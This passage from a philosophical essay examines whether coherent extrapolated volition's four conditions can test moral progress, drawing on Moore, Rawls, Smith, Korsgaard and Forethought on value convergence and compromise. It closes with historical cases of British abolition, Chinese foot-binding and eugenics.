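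Another weakness of the story is that Yudkowsky chooses the characters. He leaves out Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, and everyone who has no fear of being wrong. He also says that he will delete people's own names from any advice they give him. These rules are attractive, but they are moral rules, because they require people to admit that they could be mistaken and to claim no special treatment for themselves. A terrorist who has accepted both requirements has already abandoned much of al-Qaeda's moral outlook.

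### Methods that serve almost any goal

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make an argument that doesn't require the parties to be humble or fair. They argue that developers should train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even where most people would prefer something else. Their reason is that almost any set of goals needs these qualities to succeed. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends", and compare it to John Rawls's primary goods, such as income and liberty, which people want whatever their other goals are.

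Coherent extrapolated volition already assumes accuracy and competence, because people who knew more and thought faster would have more of both. A nurse and a poisoner both benefit from knowing which drugs are dangerous together. Neither has to give up any values to accept the first two conditions, so the two seem to contain very little morality.

"Almost any goal" allows for exceptions, and Kazeev and Phan describe a few. People tend to overrate their own abilities and prospects, which helps keep them happy and motivated. A man might finish a marathon because he wrongly believed he had a talent for running. A patient may take her medicine more reliably if she has too much confidence in it. Competence also depends on a choice of goal. How well a school is doing depends on whether we care about its pupils' later earnings, their independence or their sense of citizenship, and Kazeev and Phan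 leave that choice to the user.

A more serious problem is that accurate beliefs serve a person's goals only while he keeps those goals. A Greek who loves glory has good reason to want an accurate map of the battlefield, but much less reason to listen to the surgeon, who might make him stop wanting to fight. CEV allows new knowledge to change what people ultimately care about, and we most need help judging those changes. If the only point of knowledge is to help people get what they already want, the Greek should avoid any knowledge that would make him want something else.

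He could still value the truth for its own sake, or suspect that his love of glory is a mistake. Many people have such attitudes, which are a better reason to accept the condition than its usefulness. But an argument that relies on them no longer works for everyone. Kazeev and Phan grant that the choice to be guided by external checks, such as whether a belief fits reality, comes from a particular tradition.

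### "But is it right?"

Even someone who accepts all four conditions can ask, "My extrapolated self would approve of this, but is it right?" The English philosopher G. E. Moore made questions like this famous in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried doesn't know what "bachelor" means. But whatever natural property we propose as the meaning of "good", such as pleasantness, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean any of these properties.

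Defenders of the constitutive reading reply that two things can be identical without this being obvious. People could sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O before chemists found out. Similarly, it might take a lot of thought to see that being right is the same as being approved by our extrapolated selves.

The comparison with water and H₂O works against Moore's open question argument as he used it, because the openness of a question doesn't prove that the answer is no. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, since the molecule's structure explains water's boiling point and why ice floats. Identifying rightness with extrapolated approval would also explain some things, such as how we can be wrong about morality and why it helps to learn more. It wouldn't explain why torture would still seem wrong to us if the torturer's extrapolated self approved of it.

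On the evidential reading, it is and should be an open question whether a change that meets the four conditions is moral progress. A jury can likewise believe that a witness is reliable and still ask whether he is right in this case.

### Fair bets

Pure proceduralism treats the question as closed by holding that a result is right simply because the right procedure produced it. Rawls explained the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by contrasting gambling with a criminal trial. A trial can reach the wrong verdict even if everyone follows the rules, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial. But if people make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them has at the end is fair, and no one can say what the fair result is until the bets have been made.

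A pure proceduralist about moral progress thinks that if people change their minds in the right way, the change is progress wherever it leads, and we have nothing further to check it against. If so, we wouldn't need to show that the procedure leads to good results.

A fair betting game leaves nobody with grounds to complain about the final distribution of money, but it doesn't make that distribution better than the one the players started with. Similarly, a good procedure might show that a society was entitled to change its values without showing that the change was an improvement. The game is also fair only if nobody cheats or forces the others to play. Pure proceduralism therefore still relies on moral standards, which it applies to the procedure.

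This does reveal a weakness in the objection we began with. According to its third step, a moral standard assumes part of the answer, but that part may be undisputed. The rule against threatening witnesses is a moral rule, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty. A condition can likewise contain some morality and still be useful, as long as it doesn't favor either side of the dispute we want it to settle. We can check this by asking whether both sides could accept the condition without giving up their position.

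### How much each condition assumes

Of the four conditions, knowing more requires the least moral content. The man who gave up beef and a friend who still eats it can both agree to correct their false beliefs about cattle without conceding anything in their dispute. They may start to disagree if someone proposes that they also imagine the facts vividly. The friend could fairly ask why they should watch a film of a slaughterhouse and not one of a family enjoying Sunday dinner.

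Thinking faster needs slightly more. Both men can agree to look for contradictions in their views, but this may not take them far, since there is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction. To get further, they have to weigh arguments, which requires distinguishing insight from manipulation. The friend may say that the slaughterhouse film manipulates people, and the other man may say the same about advertisements with happy cows. Each can find a plausible rule that excludes only the other side's material.

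The wish to be better people is harder to classify because its moral content comes mainly from the person himself. Applying the condition requires only the assumption that people's wishes about their own desires should prevail over those desires. This is a substantial assumption, but it doesn't settle whether eating beef is wrong. Of two men who disagree about that, one may wish he were gentler with animals and the other may wish he were less squeamish. The condition supports both wishes, so we can't use it to determine which man is making progress. It also favors the Huckleberry Finn who would have turned in his friend. To prevent such results, we would have to specify which ideals are acceptable, and the condition would then need more moral content than either knowing more or thinking faster.

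Of the four conditions, growing up farther together needs the most moral assumptions. Someone has to decide which influences to leave out, what counts as growing up (which even Kohlberg couldn't settle by observation alone), and who takes part. The Arbital article argues against including animals at the start, because people who think animals matter might be mistaken and extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. If animals do matter, according to the article, people's extrapolated selves can be expected to realize this and protect them. But people who care about animals would then have to use some of their influence to protect them, while nobody would have to do this for human beings. The article defends this as reasonable. The man who gave up beef could reply that he and his friend disagree about exactly whether cattle should count only if people care about them.

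## Whether different people would reach the same values

The man who gave up beef and his friend who still eats it could still disagree about eating it after learning everything about cattle, thinking for years and talking it over with each other. One extrapolated self would then consider giving up beef moral progress, and the other would consider it only a change of diet. If different people converge, meaning that they arrive at the same values, the four conditions give everyone the same verdict. Otherwise, we have to ask whose extrapolated self counts.

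People can want the same thing without sharing the values behind it. Two neighbors might both want the local slaughterhouse to close, one because she pities the cattle and the other because he hates the smell. They agree until somebody proposes moving it to the next town. Their agreement may be enough for a machine that only has to decide whether to close the slaughterhouse. But the neighbors would still disagree about whether it is progress when people come to care more about cattle.

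### What better information does to disagreement

Yudkowsky says CEV doesn't force anyone to agree, but gives several reasons to expect many people would. Some disputes rest on different guesses about simple facts, and some on poor reasoning. Others come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One of them might fear that families would pressure sick relatives into asking for death. Records from countries that allow euthanasia could show how often this happens, which might settle the dispute. But the records would have no bearing on the objection of a third person who thinks it wrong to kill a patient who asks to die, even when nobody has pressured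 her.

Better information can also end an agreement, because some agreements depend on false beliefs. A farmer and a vegetarian might campaign together against a factory farm, the farmer only because he thinks it will poison his stream. If he learns that the stream is safe, he will leave the campaign.

Forethought makes the related point that people with very different values agree on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only fulfilled wishes matter would both build hospitals. But once everyone was healthy and rich, the first might want to turn people's lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would appall the second because people would have hardly any wishes left to fulfill.

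Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, after a long US government campaign against the practice, the church's president received a revelation that Mormons should give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may well be right, but their agreement with other Americans is poor evidence that reflection leads people to the same values.

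### When goodwill adds up

Yudkowsky has a more original reason for optimism. He says that the wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast cancel out because the two groups hate each other, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up, like the light waves in a laser, because both men love everyone.

Suppose a town has 100 Catholics and 100 Protestants. Each person's desire for the other group to leave has a strength of 2, and their desire to stay has a strength of 3. A proposal to expel either group then has 200 points for it and 300 against. If everyone also wants the whole town to have clean water, with a strength of only 1, that proposal has 200 points for it and none against. The town gets clean water and nobody has to leave, even though its people feel more hatred than goodwill.

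This works because the two groups are the same size. If the town has 190 Catholics and 10 Protestants, the proposal to expel the Protestants has 380 points for it and 30 against. For a tie, each Protestant would have to want to stay with a strength of 38. When most people hate the same small group, their hatred adds up just as love does, and many of history's victims belonged to small groups. CEV might still protect the Protestants if the extrapolated Catholics no longer hated them, but that protection would come from the other conditions.

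The wishes of people with goodwill can also cancel each other out. An inquisitor who loves everyone may want to burn heretical books to save people from hell, whereas Gandhi, who also loved everyone, would have wanted people to read what they liked. The inquisitor might come to agree with Gandhi if he learned that there is no hell. But someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only fulfilled wishes would still want different things for the world, even if both loved everyone and knew all the facts.

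### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what suffering is like, his desires don't conflict, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning. Unlike the torturer who wishes he didn't enjoy his work, Caligula has no wish to be different. Growing up among kinder people might have made a real emperor less cruel, but Gibbard's Caligula has no goodwill for their kindness to strengthen.

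According to Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, the philosopher Sharon Street holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that he has one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments. She therefore accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. On her view, human beings have similar reasons only because they happen to share a nature and start from similar values.

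Suppose Caligula's nurse taught him never to hurt children, and he still has this scruple, although it clashes with everything else he cares about. He thinks it over and drops it. On the constitutive reading, this change looks like moral progress for Caligula, because his extrapolated self endorses it. A defender of the evidential reading can say that he got worse and that the conditions failed to detect it, but she would then want to know how often they fail for more ordinary people.

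Christine Korsgaard, who develops ideas from Kant, thinks that Caligula must be making a mistake. Very roughly, she argues that his goals matter to him only because he chose them, so he has to value his own power to choose. Other people have the same power, so consistency requires him to value theirs. Caligula can reply that he values this power in himself because it is *his*. A miser isn't inconsistent if he values his own money and doesn't care about yours. It is hard to see how Korsgaard could answer Caligula without assuming that he already cares about other people.

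### Michael Smith's prediction

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that if anyone has moral reasons, all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. This follows from his views that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it, and that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. Being fully rational means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating well, which includes making your desires fit together into a more unified and justifiable whole.

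Smith's account allows for differences in taste because it counts a person's tastes as part of his circumstances. A wine drinker has a reason to go to the wine bar and a beer drinker doesn't, but they can agree that anyone who likes wine should go there. But Caligula could describe cruelty as his taste. Smith would have to explain why rational people would treat a love of wine as a circumstance to take into account but would lose the desire for cruelty.

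Smith's evidence is partly historical. Moral argument has already ended some disputes that once looked permanent, such as whether women should vote, and he thinks much of the remaining disagreement exists because people defer to authorities instead of thinking freely. But Forethought lists other explanations for the spread of liberal values. Their spread may be a single event that happened to go their way, and they could have lost if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because countries adopted each other's values to make trade easier and war less likely. If any of these explanations is right, people could have come to agree mostly for reasons other than good arguments.

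Sobel, replying to Smith in 1999, found no good reason to expect the desires of rational people to converge. Making each person's desires consistent doesn't seem to be enough to make them converge. Giovanni, with his expensive suit, could become consistent by growing either more generous or more callous, and Caligula's desires are already consistent.

Smith's theory also makes morality depend on people who don't exist. If even one possible person, such as an idealized Caligula, were fully rational and loved cruelty, then no moral reason would hold for all rational people. Smith would have to conclude that there are no moral reasons, including our reasons not to torture. CEV is less fragile because it depends only on actual human beings and allows a few exceptions.

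### What long reflection has produced

Philosophers have spent longer than most people correcting each other's moral reasoning, but after more than two thousand years of argument, no general theory of ethics has a majority among them. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers which theory they accepted or leaned toward, and some chose more than one. About 37% chose virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like. Deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, was chosen by 32%, and consequentialism, on which only results matter, by 31%.

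Philosophers agree more about particular questions. About 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 82% thought that abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary cases. Perhaps people can reach the same verdicts through different reasoning. But philosophers also tend to have similar politics, and they may have held these views before graduate school.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, of consequentialism, and of the view that right principles are ones nobody could reasonably reject all support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Many of those defenders disagreed, often because they didn't recognize Parfit's improved version of their theory as their own. The survey can't show whether they would agree after another thousand years, and Parfit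 often pointed out that non-religious ethics is a young subject.

In "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias look for moral disagreements that persist when people agree on the facts. They discuss research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honor in the American South. In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and dared him to step outside. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than employers in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, employers responded similarly across regions.

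Both groups of employers read the same letter, so they didn't disagree about what had happened. They may have disagreed about a background fact, such as whether a man who ignores an insult invites worse treatment later. Nisbett and Cohen traced the Southern attitude to herders, who needed a reputation for toughness because animals are easy to steal. If that is right, a Southerner who realized that nobody was going to steal his cattle might care less about insults. Or he might have come to value honor for its own sake, and care as much as before.

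Doris and Plakias also mention Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi of Arizona long before he proposed cognitive psychotherapy. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or go on to a better life, but found none. This is about as close as fieldwork has come to finding a moral disagreement between people who agree on the facts. It isn't conclusive, because the Hopi, like most people who eat chicken, may have known that birds feel pain without ever vividly imagining it.

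In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that the evidence is already fairly clear that some disagreements persist however much education, information and time to think people have. This is true of the amounts researchers have been able to study, but CEV involves imagining much larger amounts, for which we have no data.

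More reflection could drive people further apart. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten meters. They are still close together whichever way each is heading, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection instead changes each person's values in random steps, as in Schwitzgebel's model, two people's values will typically be ten times as far apart after a hundred times as many steps.

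People who reflect well respond to many of the same arguments, so their values don't change at random. If each argument closed a tenth of the remaining gap between two people, about 7% of the original gap would be left after 25 arguments. Whether reflection unites people depends on whether shared arguments or random changes have more influence, and the evidence from philosophers suggests that both have some.

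### A selfish majority

Even perfect agreement wouldn't help if people agreed on something terrible. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to be nice, as Yudkowsky fears, the rest might pass a law letting anyone with a powerful computer create innocent minds and torture them. The law wouldn't harm the voters, so only the people who care about fairness would object.

Yudkowsky has an answer for people who are sure that everyone else is rotten. They must be comparing humanity with something better, and since they are human, that idea came from a human mind. CEV is supposed to draw on the part of a person that recoils from a terrible outcome. This is a good reply to someone who thinks all people are rotten, himself included, but it doesn't help if he recoils from such outcomes and most other people don't.

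Forethought considers a more practical reason for hope, which is that people far richer than we are might behave kindly without having become much kinder. A rich person soon runs out of useful things to buy for himself, so if he cares about others even slightly, he should end up spending most of any further wealth on them. But billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away only about $50 billion a year. Some may be planning to give later, while others keep finding more things they want for themselves, such as another yacht.

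If the majority turned out to be selfish, Yudkowsky would consider starting again from an idealized human with a push toward altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow himself about three tries, because continuing until he liked the result would be gerrymandering. Like Arbital's filter against selfishness, these changes may be justified, but anyone who makes them is no longer using the four conditions as the test.

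### Counting strength as well as numbers

Yudkowsky doesn't intend CEV to be a majority vote. He says that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people want to bring back bullfighting, each with a strength of 1. Their wishes are muddled because many of them would also be upset to see a bull die. If we halve their weight, they have 60 × 1 × ½ = 30 points. Another 10 people oppose bullfighting with a strength of 4 and no muddle, and the remaining 30 don't care. The opponents have 10 × 4 = 40 points, so they prevail.

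Weighing preferences by their strength is a sensible way to protect people and animals from careless majorities. Arbital says that vegans shouldn't need to seize control of CEV, because few people would want to hurt animals strongly enough to outweigh them. But the result depends on how we measure strength, and we have no agreed unit for comparing one person's feelings with another's. If we decided that the opponents felt only half as strongly as we first thought, they would drop from 40 points to 20 and lose.

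The weights are better suited to group decisions than to testing moral progress. If the ten opponents became calmer, CEV would switch from blocking bullfighting to supporting it, even though nothing about the bulls had changed. The rule also gives full weight to Caligula, who feels strongly and is never muddled, and less weight to someone who sees both sides of a question.

### Agreeing on a deal

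People who never come to share values can still make changes they all consider improvements. Forethought describes Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trades are our most likely route to a very good future, because people who value different things can often each get most of what they want. For example, a group that wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia could have our galaxy, while a group that wanted as much happiness as possible could have all the others.

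Trade is harder between people who want the same resources for different purposes. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

A deal that everyone accepts can also leave things worse. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob pays her. Bob pays because he prefers that to the mistreatment, but he would have preferred a world without Alice. Their agreement alone doesn't make the deal moral progress. We also have to know what would have happened otherwise, and whether anyone had a right to make it happen.

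Yudkowsky explains how badly this could go in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In his example, everyone's representatives negotiate, and if they fail, a randomly chosen person rules the world. One person in a hundred is a Caligula who would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, then failure is worth at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the others. They would do better to give the Caligulas all the world's resources in exchange for not being tortured. He concludes that nobody should start negotiations from this baseline.

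### Progress for whom?

If extrapolated selves disagree, one option is to make moral progress relative to each person. Arbital already ties the meaning of "right" to the speaker's own extrapolation. If the two friends' extrapolations differ, the man who gave up beef is correct to call it progress, and his friend is correct to deny it. Their claims are compatible because each describes the speaker's own extrapolated self, even though the friends thought they were disagreeing about cattle.

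We could accept this if people's extrapolated selves were never very strange. But *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* points out that if reflection defines what is right, it could veer toward "maximize bricks!" and make that right simply by continuing. Relative progress also gives us no advantage over Caligula, who got worse by our standard but better by his when he dropped his scruple about children. We can and should still stop him, but we can't claim that the four conditions favor our values over his.

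A second option is to count as moral progress only the changes that nearly all extrapolated selves would approve of. Arbital treats CEV this way. If people agree that they don't want a machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings. The overlap in people's values might be fairly large. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites research across many countries which found that some ingredients of a good life, such as close ties to other people, matter everywhere, though the trade-offs between them vary.

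Like agreement across different settings, overlap between different people's extrapolated values fits the evidential reading best, because people who start from very different values are less likely to share a prejudice. It is harder to explain on the constitutive reading why other people's extrapolated selves should help determine what is right for me.

Requiring everyone to agree would give Caligula a veto, so we would need a threshold, such as 95%, which the four conditions don't specify. A large majority on each question also doesn't guarantee a majority on all of them. If 95% of people take the majority's side on each of 20 questions, and their dissents are independent, only about 36% take it on all 20. The amount of agreement also depends on whom we include, and different groups could agree on different things. A commenter on Arbital notes that some people would count only the living,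 others everyone who has ever lived, and others the people who might have been born in future generations.

The overlap is still useful, because judging a change requires much less agreement than designing a perfect world. Forethought asks whether people would agree on a future close to the best possible one, which is a very demanding standard for convergence. Even two people who both thought that only pleasure mattered might not meet it, since they could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain should have them. They would still agree that it was an improvement when surgeons began to use anesthetics.

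The last option is to call moral progress undefined wherever people diverge. Smith would have to say this about all of morality if rational people didn't converge. Yudkowsky's machine would stop if humanity didn't want anything coherent. But a parliament voting on euthanasia can't avoid the question by stopping, because that keeps the current law, and some extrapolated selves would object to that too. It seems better to leave only the disputed changes undefined, which brings us back to the overlap.

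### Doing without agreement

Leibo and colleagues would give up the search for shared values. They think proposals like CEV rest on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree under good enough conditions. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing together a large quilt of many colors than seeing a deep truth more clearly. The patches don't need to match as long as stitches such as courts, parliaments, treaties and habits of compromise hold them together.

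This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who thinks it unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory and designed his proposal to do nothing where people don't agree. But the quilt does draw attention to a problem CEV neglects. Catholics and Protestants in the same town need a way to live together long before anyone can tell them what their extrapolated selves would think.

As an account of moral progress, however, the quilt has the same weakness as Kitcher's pragmatic progress, which seemed to count slaveholders' finding a way to prevent revolts as an advance. Leibo and colleagues mention caste systems as one culture's idea of fairness. A caste system can keep the peace for centuries, especially if the people at the bottom have stopped complaining. Leibo and colleagues do accept limits, and they defend some widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, as practical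 tools for protecting pluralism. But someone who prefers the caste system doesn't want pluralism, and Leibo and colleagues can't tell him that he would want it if he knew more and thought longer, because they have given up that assumption.

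## How the conditions judge slavery, foot-binding and eugenics

Claims about what people would want if they knew more and thought longer are hard to check, but history includes people who did learn more and think longer. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about trading slaves. He looked back on the trade with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

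If Newton changed because he came closer to meeting one of the four conditions, that condition explains his change. If he changed for some other reason, we may still believe that a wiser Newton would have approved, but then we can use the condition only to approve the change in hindsight. People can also become morally worse as they come closer to meeting a condition. We have to rely on our present values to judge that they became worse, as we do whenever we check a test of progress against history, so it makes sense to use cases that hardly anyone now disputes.

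### British abolition

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can know, without assuming that our current beliefs are right, that people learned something when they turned against slavery. Her answer in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023) is to judge how people changed their norms. If they did so by reducing their biases or trying out new ways of living together, we have some reason to think the result is progress.

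Knowing more partly explains why people in Britain turned against slavery. Most had never seen a slave ship, and many were shocked when abolitionists published a diagram of one, with hundreds of captives packed side by side. But planters in the Caribbean saw people whipped and worked to death, and that wasn't enough to make them abolitionists.

Buchanan and Powell, drawing on Anderson, explain that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims, partly because they never have to answer to the victims as equals. They retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an affectionate French grandmother before the Revolution. In a letter to her daughter, she mentions without sympathy that the leader of a tax protest near the family's estate was tortured to death on the wheel, and she calls the punishments a fine example to anyone who might throw stones in a governor's garden.

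Slavery also produced misleading evidence. A planter who kept his slaves from learning to read could correctly observe that none of them could read. To correct his opinion of them, he needed to know what they would do if they were free, which he couldn't observe under slavery. An extrapolated planter would know this. The first condition can therefore lead even planters to approve of abolition, but it doesn't explain why so many real planters, who knew a great deal about slavery, never turned against it.

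More argument doesn't explain the change very well either. In 1688, a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania asked Christians whether they would like to be slaves. Defenders of slavery had answers, such as the claim that a slave in Jamaica lived better than a prisoner of war in Africa or a poor laborer in England. An organized British movement against the slave trade appeared only in the late 1780s. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes this timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Britain had just lost a war to colonists who praised liberty and owned slaves, and many Britons wanted to show that their country was better.

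This wish resembles the third condition, but Newton had wanted to be a good Christian all along, and for years he thought he was one. The ideal that helped end slavery also had faults. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* describes how antislavery became one of the glories of the British Empire. Most Britons who supported emancipation assumed that slavery had kept enslaved people from learning the value of wages, and that they would need to be taught it. If Britons had become more the people they wished they were, they would have freed the slaves but still looked down on them.

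The remaining condition is growing up together. Enslaved people knew most about slavery, but hardly anyone with a vote had to listen to them. At Christmas in 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and demanded wages. The strike turned into a revolt, and the authorities killed hundreds of people. Parliament voted to end slavery less than two years later. Buchanan and Powell write that the British Empire, unlike the United States, abolished slavery "without bloodshed", but this leaves out the people killed in Jamaica. Anderson thinks that protest and resistance can reach people whom argument alone does not. For example, a planter who insists that his slaves are content has to explain why they are risking their lives to be free.

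Most people wouldn't describe a revolt as "growing up together". Habermas's rules for discussion would forbid burning down a sugar works as well as whipping a slave. A defender of CEV can reply that the enslaved resorted to force because nobody would let them speak, and that they wouldn't need force in an extrapolated discussion among equals. This seems right, and such a discussion would very probably condemn slavery. But then the condition supports abolition by assuming an equality that people had to fight for.

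It's also unclear what an extrapolation in 1833 would have approved. Britain's abolition law took effect on August 1, 1834, for more than 800,000 people, but most had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for another four years. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats what followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments with free labor. Freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical to how others came to understand freedom. Planters often thought a free worker was someone who stayed on the same plantation for a wage, while many freed people wanted their own land. A well-meaning Briton who had thought about slavery for years might have approved of apprenticeship because nobody had yet shown him what was wrong with it.

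### Foot-binding

For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet to keep them very small, folding the toes under and gradually breaking the arch. It hurt for years and left many women barely able to walk. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that people knew the objections long before the practice ended. Some six hundred years earlier, a scholar had complained that little girls who had done nothing wrong were suffering endless pain. The Manchu emperors tried to ban foot-binding in the seventeenth century and failed.

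Foot-binding is a difficult case for the hope that vivid knowledge will improve people. The mothers who bound their daughters' feet had gone through it themselves and knew what it was like better than any reformer could have told them.

Mothers had a reason to bind their daughters' feet. Suppose a mother values a good marriage for her daughter at 10 and counts the pain and lameness of binding as −4. If every other family binds and she doesn't, her daughter can expect only a poor marriage, worth 2. Binding is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 and not binding is worth 2, so she binds. If she knew more about the marriage market and thought about it for another week, she would be more confident that she was right.

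But if no family bound its daughters' feet, all the girls could marry just as well without the pain, and each mother would have 10. So a mother's extrapolated self might say both that she should bind her daughter's feet and that everyone should stop. To get the right verdict from the first two conditions, we have to ask her about the custom rather than about her own daughter.

Reformers found a practical solution in the late nineteenth century. Parents joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A girl with natural feet could then count on finding a husband. Of the four conditions, growing up together comes closest to explaining this, since no family could safely have stopped alone. But the parents only needed to be able to rely on each other, not to mature or become kinder.

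Appiah thinks foot-binding ended mainly because people changed their view of what was honorable. Small feet had marked a family as respectable. After China's defeats by foreign powers, reformers began to call them a national disgrace. In 1898, the scholar Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made foreigners laugh at China as much as foot-binding. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, nearly all girls had bound feet in 1889, but thirty years later almost no young girls did.

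The third condition could explain support for foot-binding as easily as its abandonment, because people wanted to be honorable both before and after the change. In 1800, a father who became more the man he wished he were would have made sure that his daughter's feet were properly bound, but a century later the same wish would have led him to leave them alone. The appeal to national honor could also have supported either side. If the foreign powers that threatened China had admired bound feet, a reformer who cared about the country's reputation might have encouraged the practice.

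Appiah thinks the moral case against foot-binding was good all along, and that honor only made people act on it. If so, the change meets the conditions in hindsight, because the pain and lameness would still count against the custom after everyone had forgotten what foreigners thought. But the new idea of honor also harmed women whose mothers had bound their feet to make them respectable. They became objects of shame, and in some places officials fined them or made them take off the bindings, which could be very painful. A discussion that included these women might have ended the custom more gently.

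### Eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve the inherited qualities of a population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the early twentieth century, many scientists, doctors and social reformers supported it. American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people, many without their consent, and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. Supporters thought they were more enlightened than their grandparents, who had known nothing about genes.

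In "Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics" (2007), Allen Buchanan argues that false beliefs caused much of the harm of eugenics. Eugenicists thought that heredity caused most poverty, crime and drunkenness, and that people with bad genes were having so many children that civilization was in danger. Someone with ordinary values who believed this could conclude that the government should act. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in 1927, it compared the operation to compulsory vaccination. Buchanan also blames people's deference to scientists and doctors who claimed much more authority on these subjects than they had earned.

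If knowing more means having true beliefs, the first condition works very well as a test of eugenics. Many supporters of eugenics wanted something reasonable, such as healthy children and less misery, but were wrong about how to get it, like Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses the wrong box. Correcting their beliefs removes most of the case for sterilization.

A conscientious American in 1925 couldn't look up which of his beliefs were false. To learn more about heredity, he would have turned to a biology textbook, a lecture and his doctor, and any of them might have recommended eugenics. A farmer who distrusted professors would have been less likely to be misled. The "knew more" condition gives the right verdict as a standard, but people who sincerely tried to follow it often reached the wrong one. Perhaps they should have asked how the experts knew what they claimed to know, and whether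 anyone had a chance to contradict them.

Correcting factual errors about heredity doesn't settle every question about eugenics. Some terrible diseases are hereditary, and whether a government may sterilize the people who carry them is a question about rights. Many Catholics opposed compulsory sterilization, as most of us now do, because they thought nobody had the authority to impose it, whatever the genetics turned out to be.

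Thinking longer exposed one of the eugenicists' mistakes. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant, and 1 person in 100 has the condition. The variant then makes up about a tenth of all copies of the gene in the population, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If nobody with the condition has children, the variant's share after *n* generations is 0.1 / (1 + 0.1*n*). To reduce the condition to 1 person in 1,000, the share has to fall to about 0.032, which takes 22 generations, or about 550 years. The decline is slow because most copies of the variant are in healthy people who carry only one, so sterilizing the people with the condition removes few of them.

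The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917. Anyone who accepted the laws of heredity could have worked it out from what they already believed, as in Yudkowsky's example of the banana and the teddy bear. But Punnett didn't conclude that eugenics was a bad idea. He thought eugenicists also needed a way to identify the healthy carriers, who make up another 18% of the population in the calculation above. Better reasoning had shown that the method was too weak to achieve the goal, but it hadn't changed the goal.

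The third condition may even favor eugenics. Eugenicists often wished to be farsighted and rational, and regarded pity for the "unfit" as a weakness to overcome. A eugenicist who privately pitied them would have lost that pity if he had become more the person he wished he were.

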